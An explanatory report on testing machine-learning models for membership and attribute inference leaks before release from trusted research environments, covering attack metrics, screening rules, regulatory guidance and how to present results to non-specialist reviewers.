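Yeom and colleagues prove that a successful attribute attack can also be used as a membership attack. Someone who has a complete record hides one attribute, runs the attribute attack, and declares the record a member if the guess is correct. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of training records whose hidden attribute is guessed correctly, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the same share for other records. In the example these are 0.30 and 0.20, so the membership advantage is 0.10, the same as the attribute advantage. The attribute risk ratio is TPR / FPR, so a correct guess multiplies the odds of membership by 1.5.

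Any limit on membership advantage that holds for every possible attack, such as the one differential privacy provides, therefore also limits attribute advantage. A low result from one membership attack does not guarantee that attribute advantage is low.

Yeom and colleagues say in their introduction that they know of no similar result in the other direction, but they prove a weaker one later in the paper. The attacker fills the gap with a random value and runs a membership attack on the completed record. If the attack classifies the record as a member, the attacker guesses that value, and otherwise makes no guess. The attribute advantage is the membership advantage divided by the number of possible values. With five levels of blood pressure, for example, a membership advantage of 0.2 gives an attribute advantage of 0.04. *SoK* restates this result without strengthening it.

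Even this weaker result can overstate what the attacker learns. Suppose a membership attack labels all five versions of a member's record as members and every version of a non-member's record as non-members. The attacker then picks one of the five values at random for each member, which is right 20% of the time, and makes no guess for non-members. The attribute advantage is 0.2, although the attacker has learned nothing about which value is correct.

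Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, tested five membership attacks on several types of classifier. The attacks could identify members but could not distinguish a member from a very similar non-member. Three attribute attacks built on them had almost no advantage at recovering exact values, even when the models overfitted heavily. The attribute attacks did much better at finding values close to the true ones, and improved as overfitting increased.

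Yeom and colleagues had more success with models that predict a quantity. They inferred genetic attributes from models that predict warfarin dose, using the records of 4,819 patients who took the drug. The attribute advantage was sizeable and grew with overfitting, although it stayed below the membership advantage. An attack that ran a membership attack on each possible value of the attribute did better than the direct attribute attack. On a model trained on Netflix data, neither attack could effectively infer which films people had rated.

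## What a result supports in a release decision

A successful attack is stronger evidence than an unsuccessful one. If an attack identifies members far more often than chance, and the held-out records are a fair comparison, the model leaks information about which records it was trained on. If the attack finds nothing, a different attack may still work. Preen and Smith therefore say that a test can justify ruling out a model's release but cannot certify that the model is safe.

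A pass is evidence that a model doesn't leak, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well the attack detects leaks. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models submitted to a trusted research environment (TRE) leak, and that the attack never gives a false alarm. If it detects 14 of the 20, six leaking models remain among the 86 that pass, so a pass lowers the chance of a leak from 20% to 7%. If it detects only four, 16 remain among the 96 that pass, and the chance is still 17%. Nobody knows the real detection rate, because leaks that no current attack can find aren't counted.

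### Cut-offs and who sets them

Output checkers apply numerical rules to ordinary statistics. A table cell must contain a minimum number of people, and TREs typically require a regression to have at least ten more records than parameters. A cell count directly measures how many people a number describes, but an attack's AUC is a much less direct measure of disclosure risk because it depends on the attack and averages over everyone in the test. DARE UK says that no single AUC value marks a bad result.

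Several numerical cut-offs do exist, but they answer narrower questions:

| Result | Source of the cut-off | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| AUC with a p-value of 0.05 or less | SACRO-ML's default | The attack probably beats guessing, perhaps only slightly |
| FDIF above 0.5 with a low p-value | SACRO-ML's documentation | Members are much more common among the highest-scored records than among the lowest-scored |
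| Precision of at least 95% at a base rate of 10% | Jebreel and colleagues | An attacker can usually trust a positive result |
| AUC in the highest fifth of all settings tried | Preen and Smith | The settings are riskier than most others on the same data |

None of these is a limit for release, because the acceptable risk also depends on how harmful it would be to reveal membership and on who will have access to the model. A TRE might reasonably release a model of exam results to the public but refuse to release a model of addiction treatment that leaks just as much.

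That judgement belongs mainly to the people responsible for the data. DARE UK recommends that the data controller, the organisation legally responsible for the records, approve the disclosure controls that a TRE applies to models. It wants data governance and ethics committees to consider the risks and controls when they review a project, and to involve members of the public. It also recommends that public registers of data use list the trained models and the controls on their release.

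The output checker then applies the agreed policy to a particular model. Preen and Smith note that most TREs have a person check outputs against principles and consider the context, instead of applying rules mechanically. For example, a strict rule against zeros would block a table showing that nobody born without a certain organ developed cancer of that organ, even though that zero is harmless. Checking a model requires the same kind of judgement, but the TRE should agree its criteria before the attack. Otherwise, researchers who have spent months on a model will have a strong incentive to argue that whatever result they got is acceptable.

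### Screening settings before training

A TRE can save a lot of computation by starting with the cheapest checks:

| Check | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Settings | The researcher's planned settings |
| Structure | The trained model and its training records |
| Worst-case attack | The model's outputs for training and held-out records, and a small attack classifier |
| Likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) | Usually 50 to 100 shadow models |

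Preen and Smith used their LiRA results to test whether the settings alone could identify the riskiest models. On one dataset, of 1,776 intensive care patients, they labelled the fifth of combinations of settings with the highest attack AUC as high-risk. They trained a small decision tree to predict this label from the settings, turned the tree into a few readable rules, and tried the rules on five other datasets:

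| Model type | Average accuracy of the rules | High-risk settings that the rules caught | Flagged settings that were high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 91.4% | 86–98% | 68–77% |
| Random forest | 95.2% | 87–95% | 80–87% |
| XGBoost | 94.1% | 78–94% | 76–92% |

The accuracy figures overstate how well the rules work, because only a fifth of the combinations are high-risk and a rule that called everything low-risk would be 80% accurate. The last two columns, which show the range over the five datasets, are more informative. The rules catch most of the riskiest settings, but they also raise some false alarms. A false alarm does little harm at this stage because the researcher can try other settings.

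The main rule for decision trees flags a tree if its settings allow eight or more levels, leaves of seven or fewer records, and splits of groups of 15 or fewer. DARE UK's example file of safety rules requires only five records per leaf, so a deep tree could meet that requirement and still be among the riskiest fifth. For random forests and XGBoost, the rules mostly flag models with many deep trees. The software's default settings are high-risk for all three model types under these rules, so a researcher who keeps them will usually start with a risky model.

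Avoiding high-risk settings reduced accuracy only slightly in the experiments. The most accurate decision trees already had low-risk settings on every dataset except the one of heart failure patients, where avoiding high-risk settings lowered the model's AUC (a measure of how well it predicts the outcome) by 0.0011. For random forests on another dataset, the model's AUC fell by 0.005 and the attack's by 0.13. Preen and Smith suggest that researchers who want to release a model with high-risk settings should first have to show that they need them. That seems fair, because the researchers can compare the model's accuracy with and without those settings before anyone runs an attack.

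The evidence covers only tree-based models that choose between two outcomes. Rules for neural networks would need their own experiments.

### Relative and absolute risk

DARE UK found that the same settings could give an attack AUC of about 0.5 (guessing) on one dataset and about 1.0 (a perfect attack) on another, which seems to contradict the idea of general rules about settings. However, Preen and Smith found that the ranking of settings from least to most risky stays fairly similar across datasets.

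Both can be true. In this invented example, the order of the settings is the same on both datasets, but the level of risk is very different:

| Settings | Attack AUC on dataset 1 | Attack AUC on dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow tree, large leaves | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Medium tree, medium leaves | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Deep tree, small leaves | 0.52 | 1.00 |

DARE UK's finding is about absolute risk, or how much a particular model reveals, while Preen and Smith's is about relative risk, or which settings reveal more than others on the same data.

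In the real experiments, the rankings were similar but not identical. The average Kendall's τ over pairs of datasets was 0.64 for decision trees, 0.67 for XGBoost and 0.72 for random forests. If there are no ties, this means that on average 82% to 86% of pairs of settings were in the same order on both datasets. The weakest agreement, for decision trees on two of the datasets, was 0.45, or about 73% of pairs.

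The label "high-risk" therefore means only that the settings are in the top fifth for that dataset. A fifth of the settings are labelled "high-risk" and the rest "low-risk", whether every possible model is safe on that dataset or every one leaks badly. A researcher can use the rules to help choose between settings, but an output checker cannot use them to decide whether the finished model is safe to release.

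### Structural checks after training

Once the model exists, the checker can examine how it divides up the training records. Preen and Smith adapt three checks from ordinary statistics:

- **Parameters against records.** The model should have at least ten more training records than parameters, as in a regression. A forest of 100 trees, each with 30 yes-or-no questions, has at least 3,000 parameters and so needs at least 3,010 records.
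- **Small groups.** The model should not single out very few people. In a decision tree, the checker counts the training records in each leaf. For other models, the checker can count how many training records receive the same output, to some level of precision.
- **Overconfident predictions.** No predicted probability should be below k/N, where k is the minimum group size and N is the number of training records. If k is 10 and N is 1,000, a model that gives any patient less than a 1% chance of dying fails.

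The overconfidence check can find problems that the group-size check misses. Suppose 40 training patients share a leaf and all of them survived. The group is large, but anyone who knows that a training patient belongs in that leaf can infer that the patient survived. Preen and Smith acknowledge that the overconfidence check may seem too strict.

The parameter check is probably the least useful for neural networks. Many have far more parameters than training records, so the check would fail most of them regardless of how much they leak. Preen and Smith tested it only on tree-based models.

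Preen and Smith compared the three checks with the same LiRA results. Some models that passed the checks were still vulnerable, while only a handful of those that failed all three showed no vulnerability. They conclude that structural risk is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability to LiRA, so a bad result on the checks predicts a successful attack, but a good result does not rule one out.

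"Sufficient" is a strong word for this evidence, because Preen and Smith count any LiRA result above zero as vulnerability. Even an attack that assigned random scores would nearly always have an average true positive rate (TPR) above zero at a low false positive rate over ten runs. When they counted only statistically significant TPRs, the difference between models with and without structural risk disappeared. FDIF supports their conclusion better, since it was usually significant and tended to be higher for models with structural risk. Failing all three checks is a good reason to send a model back before using computation on LiRA, but it does not prove that an attacker could identify anyone.

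None of the three checks covers unusual or repeated records in the training data. CNIL, France's data protection regulator, lists both as warning signs in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). In one of its examples, researchers train a model on households' electricity use to recognise their appliances. If only a few households in the study own a particular appliance, the model may be much more confident about them than about households outside the study with the same appliance. An attacker could use this difference to work out which homes were in the study. CNIL considers an attack test necessary here because the data include rare cases and the model has many parameters. It also warns that a test may be needed even when there are no warning signs.

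### When to stop testing

CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks and moving on to harder ones. If an easy attack extracts personal data, the owner can either stop and assume that all the training data are equally exposed, or continue testing to find out which kinds of data are at risk.

CNIL gives the example of a hospital that takes a language model trained on public text and fine-tunes it on pseudonymised medical reports. Simple questions to the model reveal some personal data from the public text. The hospital could stop testing at this point and treat the medical reports as equally easy to extract, but it has good reason to keep testing, because a model that reveals only public information needs very different safeguards from one that reveals patients' reports.

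A TRE that only has to decide on release can usually stop testing once a model convincingly fails one attack. If the model passes, there is always another attack to try, so the best the TRE can do is decide in advance which attacks a project requires, with stronger attacks for more sensitive data and wider release.

### What to do after a poor result

Retraining with safer settings is usually the first option to try. It takes researchers' time and computation, but Preen and Smith's results suggest that the loss of accuracy is often small. CNIL also suggests removing duplicates, combining detailed categories, and removing rare records. Removing rare records may make the model worse for patients with rare conditions, who may need it most.

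Repeated retraining can also produce a pass by luck. Suppose a leaking model passes the test one time in five because the test is small and noisy. If the researchers submit five versions that leak equally, the chance that at least one passes is 67%. The TRE should therefore record every attempt and be suspicious of a narrow pass after several failures.

Differential privacy also protects against future attacks, but it usually makes the model less accurate. Preen and Smith cite earlier research that found problems with differential privacy in practice and often got better results from ordinary measures against overfitting. They also point out that its protection is weaker for groups. If ε is 1 for one person, it is 10 for a group of ten people, which is practically no guarantee. A TRE needs to take this into account if it is worried about revealing something about a whole family or a small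 village.

If the researchers cannot make the model safe enough to hand over, the TRE can keep it on a server and let outsiders send queries. ICO's *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, explains that this prevents white-box attacks but not black-box ones. It suggests monitoring queries for suspicious behaviour and limiting how many each user can send. It also suggests hiding the model's confidence scores if attackers could exploit them, although genuine users may need them to decide whether to trust a prediction.

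Query limits protect a population much more than they protect one person. At 100 queries a day, an attacker would need 1,000 days to test all 100,000 adults in a district. But a basic LiRA attack on one person takes only one query to the target model, and DARE UK's attribute attack on the invented Member of Parliament takes 20. Hiding the model's confidence scores doesn't stop every attack either, because an attacker who knows the true outcomes can still exploit any gap between the model's training and test accuracy.

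Hosting also has continuing costs, since somebody has to run the server, control access and investigate suspicious queries. DARE UK recommends that projects budget for this and that an outside party test the limits. If the model is a certified medical device, the TRE may also be legally required to maintain the original data and the training software.

Contracts are another option. DARE UK suggests adding clauses to the model's user licence and to researchers' declarations, and using a contract to specify who is responsible for any query limits after release. These measures mainly take lawyers' time. They may deter a hospital or university with a reputation to protect, but they do not bind someone who steals the model, and a TRE is unlikely to notice an attack on a downloaded copy. CNIL says legal and contractual guarantees can complement technical protection but not replace it.

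The remaining option is to refuse release. This protects the people in the training data from attacks by outsiders, but it also keeps the model from clinics and other researchers, as a general ban on release would. Approved researchers may still be able to use the model inside the TRE. Refusal is easier to justify when the team has already tried safer settings and found that the model doesn't work without the risky ones.

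### What regulators say about attack tests

The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, does not apply to anonymous information. But if a model is not anonymous, the organisation that releases it and those that use it have legal duties to the people in its training data. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which consists mainly of the EU's national regulators, concluded that regulators cannot assume that every model trained on personal data is anonymous and must judge each case separately.

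The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could obtain personal data about the people in its training data, either directly from the model or through queries. This must be true for each person in the training data, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB does not set a numerical threshold for "insignificant" or choose a metric.

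Average metrics are weak evidence of anonymity because every person must be protected. In the earlier example, the attack identifies ten of the 1,000 members with certainty. The AUC is only 0.51, but the likelihood of identification is far from insignificant for those ten. The TPR at a low FPR and measures of the risk to each record are more relevant to the legal question.

The phrase "reasonably likely" also means that an owner who gets a high result from a worst-case attack still has to consider whether a realistic attacker could exploit the weakness. A low result does not establish that the model is anonymous. The EDPB tells regulators that passing tests against well-known, state-of-the-art attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

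Besides test results, the EDPB expects evidence of how the owner selected the data, what the owner did to limit overfitting, whether the training used methods such as differential privacy, and who tested the model, when and how. A public model may need more testing than one that only employees can use. If the owner's documents do not show that the measures were effective, a regulator may find that the owner breached the duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has attacked the model.

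Under CNIL's 2026 guidance, the owner of a model trained on personal data will in most cases need to include attack results to show that the model is anonymous. If the model is not anonymous but is inside a system meant to prevent extraction, the owner always needs to test the whole system. CNIL recommends repeating the analysis as attacks improve.

It also describes what happens if a model that passed turns out to leak. The owner may have to report a data breach within 72 hours, and CNIL may require the owner to retrain or withdraw the model. But the owner may avoid liability if the original analysis was thorough and well documented, the new attack was unforeseeable, and the owner responded properly. A documented pass can therefore have legal value even though it doesn't prove the model is safe.

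EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted in July, also updates the EU's general guidance on anonymity, an opinion from 2014. Under the draft, data are anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data or infer information about the person. If the data fail any of these criteria, the owner needs to analyse them further before deciding whether they are anonymous. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

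Under the draft, the same information can be anonymous for one recipient and personal for another, depending on what each can do with it. This matters for attack tests. The owner of a public model would have to consider everyone who might obtain it. The draft cites a case about a press release intended for journalists, in which the EU's highest court considered the skills of investigative reporters as well as those of ordinary readers.

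Second, the EDPB wants owners to consider whether an identification technique is precise and reliable enough for someone to distinguish a person and treat them differently. This makes an attack's precision at a realistic base rate more relevant than its membership advantage. But the standard is hard to apply to the employment agency in DARE UK's example, which might reject candidates because of an unreliable attack. The agency would still treat those candidates differently, even if the attack was wrong about them.

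Failing to show anonymity can have stricter consequences for health data. According to the University of Helsinki's *How to ensure anonymity of AI systems?*, Finnish law on the secondary use of health data and the EU's European Health Data Space rules require AI systems developed with such data to be anonymous. Where this requirement applies, contracts and query limits help only if they make the likelihood of identification insignificant.

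The EDPB's opinions do not bind the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), because the UK has left the EU. In its guidance, the ICO says that anyone who trains a model and provides it to others should assess whether it contains personal data or could reveal them under attack, and should take steps to reduce the risk. The provider remains responsible for assessing the risk from how its clients use the model, and may need to work with them to do so. If the model stores training records, as support vector machines do, the ICO treats handing over the model as a transfer of personal data.

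Guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) describes membership inference attacks but sets no pass mark for a test. Its audit toolkit, *Information security and integrity*, lists protection against these attacks among the measures the ICO expects. Preen and Smith describe the ICO's advice as general, without the practical guidance and tools that a trusted research environment (TRE) needs.

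More detailed UK rules are coming. Jameson's *Mind the gap* reports that in October 2026 the UK regulator published its expectations for developers of generative AI, covering five topics that include models and personal data. These expectations are aimed at companies that build large generative models, not at TREs that release a hospital's prediction model. The regulator also has a new legal duty to write a code of practice on AI, which Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) does not expect to take effect until 2027.

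## Explaining results to reviewers who are not specialists

Most people who act on attack simulation results do not work in machine learning. *Perspectives & Recommendations on the Development of Safe AI* (Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues) reports on three workshops with members of the public, researchers and data providers. The data providers ranked six considerations for releasing a model from a trusted research environment (TRE), putting attack results first and legal agreements last. But a clear majority did not feel equipped to assess AI projects, and some declined to rank privacy techniques because they knew too little about them. They rely most on evidence they cannot check themselves, so the wording of the TRE's report matters a great deal.

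### Who reads the results

| Reader | Decision | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Output checker | Whether this model may leave the TRE | How many people the model exposes, and how far to trust the test |
| Data governance or ethics committee | Whether a project may use the data, and under what controls | What a leak would reveal about people, and which tests the model will have to pass |
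| Public representative | What to advise the committee about risk and benefit | The same, without technical terms |

A committee usually decides on an application before the model exists, so it has no attack results to consider. Hotchkiss and colleagues recommend that researchers complete one risk assessment with their application and another when the model is ready. TRE staff would add the attack results to the second. They also recommend that an AI expert, a clinician and at least one member of the public advise on each application, with a lay summary provided for the public members.

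DARE UK labels each recommendation with the groups that must carry it out and those that only need to understand it. It proposes either training committee members or having an expert review applications and advise the committee. An expert adviser is probably more realistic for a committee that sees one or two such projects a year.

At the public workshop, one participant with a rare condition worried about being easier to identify because fewer people are like them. An average over all patients does not show whether that is true, so the report also needs to cover the most exposed people.

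### Appendix F of the Green Paper

DARE UK drafted explanations of the metrics in Appendix F of its 2022 Green Paper, for use in the report that TRE staff receive after a simulation. The project's core team included two lay members, and a public panel of eight people met online five times to discuss technical, legal and ethical questions, using videos, live polls and word clouds. According to DARE UK's public summary, the panel considered what level of risk is acceptable and how to balance risks against benefits. DARE UK's account of the panel does not mention testing whether readers understood Appendix F.

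The appendix rightly begins with the probability that a record was in the training data if the attacker concludes that it was, and explains that this probability depends on the base rate. Even a reader who remembers only the example, in which an attack catches 80% of members but is right about only 4% of the people it flags, will have learned something important.

The arithmetic is less reliable. Several figures are wrong in ways that could change a reader's conclusion:

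| Printed in Appendix F | Correct figure | Possible effect on a reader |
|---|---|---|
| A precision of 0.54 when half the tested people are members | 0.60 | The attack looks barely better than tossing a coin |
| A precision of 0.01 for the same attack when 1% are members | 0.015 | The attack seems to have added nothing to the 1% |
| 0.89 in the calculation of an AUC | 0.81 | Anyone who repeats the sum gets 0.635, which is outside the range DARE UK gives for chance, instead of 0.595, which is inside it |
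| A frequency difference (FDIF) of 1, using the top and bottom 10% | About 0.5 | A real result of 0.5 looks half as serious as the example, although it is equally serious |

The entry on advantage describes attribute inference but gives the formula for membership advantage. A committee member could therefore take a high figure to mean that the model reveals diagnoses, when the test only measured whether it reveals whose records were in the training data.

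Some of the advice is also too simple. According to the appendix, an attack is unsuccessful if its precision is close to zero. But in DARE UK's example, a precision of 4% is four times the 1% the attacker started with. The appendix also describes an attack with an AUC of 0.5 as useless to an attacker, although according to its next section, an attack can fail on average and still succeed at the extremes.

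The text has "lay explanations" in its title, but its vocabulary is hard for lay readers. Its explanation of FDIF involves an oracle who hands records to an attacker, and a range of three standard deviations from the mean. The clearest passage explains accuracy, one of the less useful metrics, and it works because readers can count the pictures in its example. A model recognises eight of ten dogs and nine of ten muffins, so it labels 17 of 20 pictures correctly, or 85%.

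### Percentages that leave out the group

In DARE UK's fictional story about a Member of Parliament (MP) and a cancer study, a diagram shows a "92% chance of belonging to the study". The diagram omits the base rate, which is the share of the population that took part. If that share were only 1%, the chance could be as low as about 10%.

The public summary has a similar problem. Its example of a conclusion that DARE UK hopes tests will support is a "40% chance" that an attack would re-identify someone in the training data. This could mean that four attacks in ten identify at least one person, that each person has a 40% chance of being identified, or that 40% of the people the attack names were really in the data. For a model trained on 1,000 patients, the first reading could mean that one patient is exposed and the second that about 400 are.

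The documentation for TAPAS, a toolkit for testing the privacy of synthetic data, makes a similar error to DARE UK's. It defines the false positive rate as the probability of a correct guess about a negative record, when it should be the probability of a wrong one. A reader who relied on that definition would think an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% was hopeless, when it is in fact right about 99.9% of non-members.

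Hotchkiss and colleagues compare ordinary and privacy-protected models in a table that lists results such as 0.76 and 0.74 under "Attack Metric" but doesn't name the metric. They also report that 82% of the public participants were happy for AI research to use their data inside a trusted research environment, 12% outside one and "0.06%" not at all. The last figure should be about 6%. Before an explanation goes to a committee, someone who didn't write it should recalculate every number in it.

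### What SACRO-ML's reports contain

The package page for SACRO-ML version 2.0.1 advertises "a simple human-readable report". AI-SDC's report-writing code from before that version produces a report that opens with a short account of the worst-case attack, followed by the settings, the metrics, a chart and a glossary.

The introduction explains the purpose of the attack and the baseline runs in ordinary language. It also states that a successful attack classifier means the model is unsafe and "should not be allowed to be released from the TRE". That is too strong, because the text does not define success. Under the package's default test, an attack only slightly better than guessing counts as a success if the sample is large enough.

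Other parts would confuse a reader with no training:

- The glossary explains AUC only as "Area Under the ROC curve".
- The text describes the baseline curves on the chart as blue in one place and grey in another, but the code that draws the chart receives only the results of the real attacks.
- A placeholder, "[ADD URL]", stands where a reference should be.
- The summary of repeated attacks rounds each metric to two decimal places, so a true positive rate of 0.4% appears as 0.00. Among 1,000 patients, that is four people.
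- The report on the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) labels each record's score "LiRA Probability", which invites the same misreading as the MP's 92%.

The text also gives no base rate or estimate of how many flagged people would really be members, so it lacks the best feature of Appendix F. Smith and colleagues plan to make the package's results easier to interpret. A TRE that uses version 2.0.1 should print a report and check whether these problems remain.

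SafeModel, the part of the package that checks a researcher's settings, has the opposite weakness, because it gives a clear recommendation but explains it in technical terms. In the sample file in SACRO-ML's documentation, the recommendation is "Do not allow release" because the parameter min_samples_leaf is 1 and should be at least 5, and because the user has not called the function fit() or has deleted saved values. This means that the settings allow the model to base a prediction on a single patient, when the TRE requires at least five, and that the file has no record of proper training.

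Hotchkiss and colleagues instead offer reviewers a single score. Their AI Risk Index adds up points for the type of model, the data, the form of release, the privacy technique and any attacks the model fails. The points are based on rankings from the workshops. In their example, a decision tree trained on genetic data, questionnaires and brain scans fails a membership attack and scores 306, which is "medium risk".

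The index helps reviewers remember to consider more than the attack. But because its points are added together, a safer form of release can offset a poor result on the attack test, and reviewers can't tell from a total of 306 how many patients the attack found. A committee that uses such an index should also see the attack result next to it.

### Results as counts of people

Suppose that a model's training data cover 1,000 of the 100,000 adults in a district, and that someone runs an attack on all 100,000. A broad attack flags many people, and a selective attack flags very few:

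| | Flagged, in the data | Flagged, not in the data | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad attack | 600 | 39,600 | 40,200 |
| Selective attack | 201 | 99 | 300 |

The membership advantage, which is 0.2 for both attacks, hides this difference. Percentages can be just as misleading:

| Attack | Poor sentence | Better sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | "The attack identified 60% of the patients." | "Out of 100,000 adults, the attack would flag 40,200, of whom 600 were in the data. That is about 1 in 67, compared with 1 in 100 before the attack." |
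| Selective | "The attack missed 80% of the patients." | "Out of 100,000 adults, the attack would flag 300, of whom 201 were in the data. That is about two in three, compared with 1 in 100 before the attack." |

The poor sentences are true, but the first makes a weak attack sound alarming and the second makes a dangerous one sound harmless. It would be worse to write that the selective attack has a false positive rate of 0.1%, so a flagged person is 99.9% certain to be in the data. That is false, because 99 of the 300 flagged people are not in the data. The 0.1% is a share of the 99,000 people outside the data, not of the people flagged. Appendix F could encourage this mistake, because its definition of "false alarm rate" doesn't make clear which of these two groups the rate is a share of.

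Copying the counts from the test does not solve the problem. In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, 60% of the people the broad attack flags would be members, far more than in the district. The report needs to give results for the group of people an attacker might actually test.

There may be more than one such group. If an attacker had a list of the 5,000 people admitted to the hospital that year, including all 1,000 in the data, the same attacks would give different results. The broad attack would flag 2,200 people, of whom 600 were in the data, and the selective attack would flag 205, of whom 201 were in the data. If the TRE does not know which group an attacker would start with, it can report both sets of counts.

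Counts can also look more certain than they are. If the selective attack wrongly flagged one of 1,000 non-members in the test, the 95% interval for the number of people wrongly flagged in the district runs from about 3 to 550, so the share of flagged people who were in the data could be anywhere from 27% to 99%. The report should give the interval alongside the estimate of 99 people wrongly flagged.

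### Evidence that counts help

Psychologists call counts of this kind natural frequencies. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* defines them as whole-number counts that preserve the structure of the sample, so readers can see how each part relates to the whole. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives the standard medical example. Of 10,000 women who attend breast screening, 100 have cancer, and 80 of these have a positive mammogram. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 have a positive mammogram. So 80 of the 1,030 women with a positive result (7.8%) have cancer, even though the test detects 80% of cancers.

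In a typical experiment, researchers give some participants the information as percentages and others the same information as counts. Each participant then works out how likely a positive result is to be right. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, cite a meta-analysis of such experiments by McDowell and Jacobs. Three individual studies tested more specific groups: *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (medical students), *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* (managers and business students), and *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*. The shares of correct answers were:

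| Study | With percentages | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |
| Medical students, four tasks | 7% | 45% |
| Managers and business students, four tasks | 20% | 39% |
| Prenatal test results | Almost none | Almost 30% |

These are large effects. Among the managers and business students, counts made the odds of a correct answer about 2.8 times as high. In the prenatal study, the effect size (phi, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one) was between 0.37 and 0.41. The medical students improved from 1% to 59% on the simplest task and by about 30 percentage points on each of the other three.

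But even with counts, most people got the answer wrong. Weber and colleagues found that many participants converted the counts back into probabilities and then got lost in the calculation. A TRE can avoid this by doing the calculation itself and printing the answer, "201 of the 300". The experiments tested whether people could work out such an answer, not whether they would understand it in a finished report, and none used the results of a privacy attack. They are still good evidence against giving a committee the TPR, the FPR and the base rate and leaving it to combine them.

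Brase and Hill (2015) reviewed two decades of this research in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science* and found that pictures can also help, and that people differ considerably in how well they do. Researchers mostly agree on how to build a problem that people can solve, but they still disagree about why counts help.

*Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, an editorial introducing a collection of studies, summarises several results that could help a TRE. Tree diagrams and tables of counts improve performance further. Grids, which show the counts as a picture, help patients with poor number skills most. A short lesson using trees made intelligence analysts' probability estimates more coherent, so a similar lesson might be worth adding to output checkers' training. Experienced managers gained less from counts than business students did.

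Asking reviewers whether a report is clear may not show whether they understand it. In the prenatal study, participants rated the percentages about as useful as the counts, even though almost nobody who saw percentages reached the right answer. It would be better to give a few committee members a draft, ask them how many of the flagged people were really in the data, and rewrite the report if they cannot answer.

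### Explaining differential privacy

Some models come with a mathematical guarantee as well as test results, and the guarantee is even harder to explain. In *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020), Xiong, Wang and colleagues ran four online experiments in which people considered giving personal information to a health app. They compared ordinary differential privacy, which adds noise to combined data, with a local version, which adds noise to each person's data. The first two experiments measured whether people would share information of low and high sensitivity. The other two examined the reasons for their decisions and how well they understood the descriptions of differential privacy.

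People understood more when the description explained the technique's implications instead of its definition or how it works. They were also more willing to share data under the local version, which gives stronger protection. This suggests they had grasped the difference.

*Don't Look at the Data!* (2023) summarises other research with less encouraging results. People said they understood explanations of differential privacy, but objective tests showed that their comprehension was quite low. In one study, explanations had little effect on willingness to share data because people had decided before they read about the protection. A committee's approval is therefore weak evidence that its members understood the risk.

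For a trained model, the useful implication is how much an attack could change what someone believes about a patient. Suppose that 1 in 100 people are in the data. The guarantee limits how far any attack can raise that probability for a person it flags:

| ε | Highest possible probability after the attack |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 in 100 |
| 1 | 2.7 in 100 |
| 5 | 60 in 100 |
| 10 | More than 99 in 100 |

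Hotchkiss and colleagues report a general consensus that values of ε between 1 and 10 can provide robust protection in certain settings. A committee might be less reassured by ε = 5 if it knew that the guarantee still allows an attacker's confidence that a person's record was in the training data to rise from 1% to 60%. Real attacks may achieve far less, but only tests can provide evidence of that.

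DARE UK's glossary also misstates the differential privacy guarantee as limiting changes in probability to a factor of ε, when the correct factor is e^ε. With ε = 1, the glossary's version would allow no change, which would be perfect privacy, while the correct version allows probabilities to change by a factor of up to about 2.7.

### A model report

The following report describes a hypothetical test of the selective attack. It fits on about half a page, and the technical figures would go in an appendix.

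> The tester recommends that the TRE does not release this model, which predicts survival in intensive care, in its present form. The researchers trained it on 1,000 patients from a district of 100,000 adults. The test examined whether someone with a copy of the model could work out who those patients were, and so learn that they had been in intensive care. The tester ran a strong attack, LiRA, on the 1,000 patients and on 1,000 others from the same hospital whose records were not used in training. The attack flagged 201 of the training patients and one of the others. Guessing would have flagged similar numbers in both groups. If someone ran this attack on every adult in the district, it would flag about 300 people, of whom about 201 would really be in the data. The number of people wrongly flagged is uncertain, and could be anywhere from 3 to 550. The estimate also assumes that the model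 responds to healthy adults as it does to patients outside its training data, which the tester could not check. A real attacker would probably have less information than the tester and might do worse. The other 799 patients are not necessarily safe, because a different attack might find them. The tester did not examine whether the model reveals other facts about a patient, or what someone could learn by comparing it with a later version. The researchers could retrain the model with safer settings and submit it again. The output checker makes the final decision.

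The recommendation comes first because some readers will read only that. The report states the harm before the attack results because 201 identifications would matter much less in a survey about exam results. Smith and colleagues describe a viewer that shows output checkers the files researchers want to take out, alongside a description of the risk. A text of this length could serve as that description.

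A report on a model that passes needs equal care, because "the attack found no leak" can sound like a guarantee. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) give the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in 1,000. If it examines 1,000 training records, it will flag about one by chance even if the model leaks nothing. A few more would not stand out, so the test could miss a leak that affects several patients. They call the level below which a leak can go unnoticed the test's detection limit, a term from laboratory measurement. A better sentence would be: "The attack flagged two of the 1,000 patients, about as many as chance would produce, but this test could not have detected a leak that exposes only a few people."

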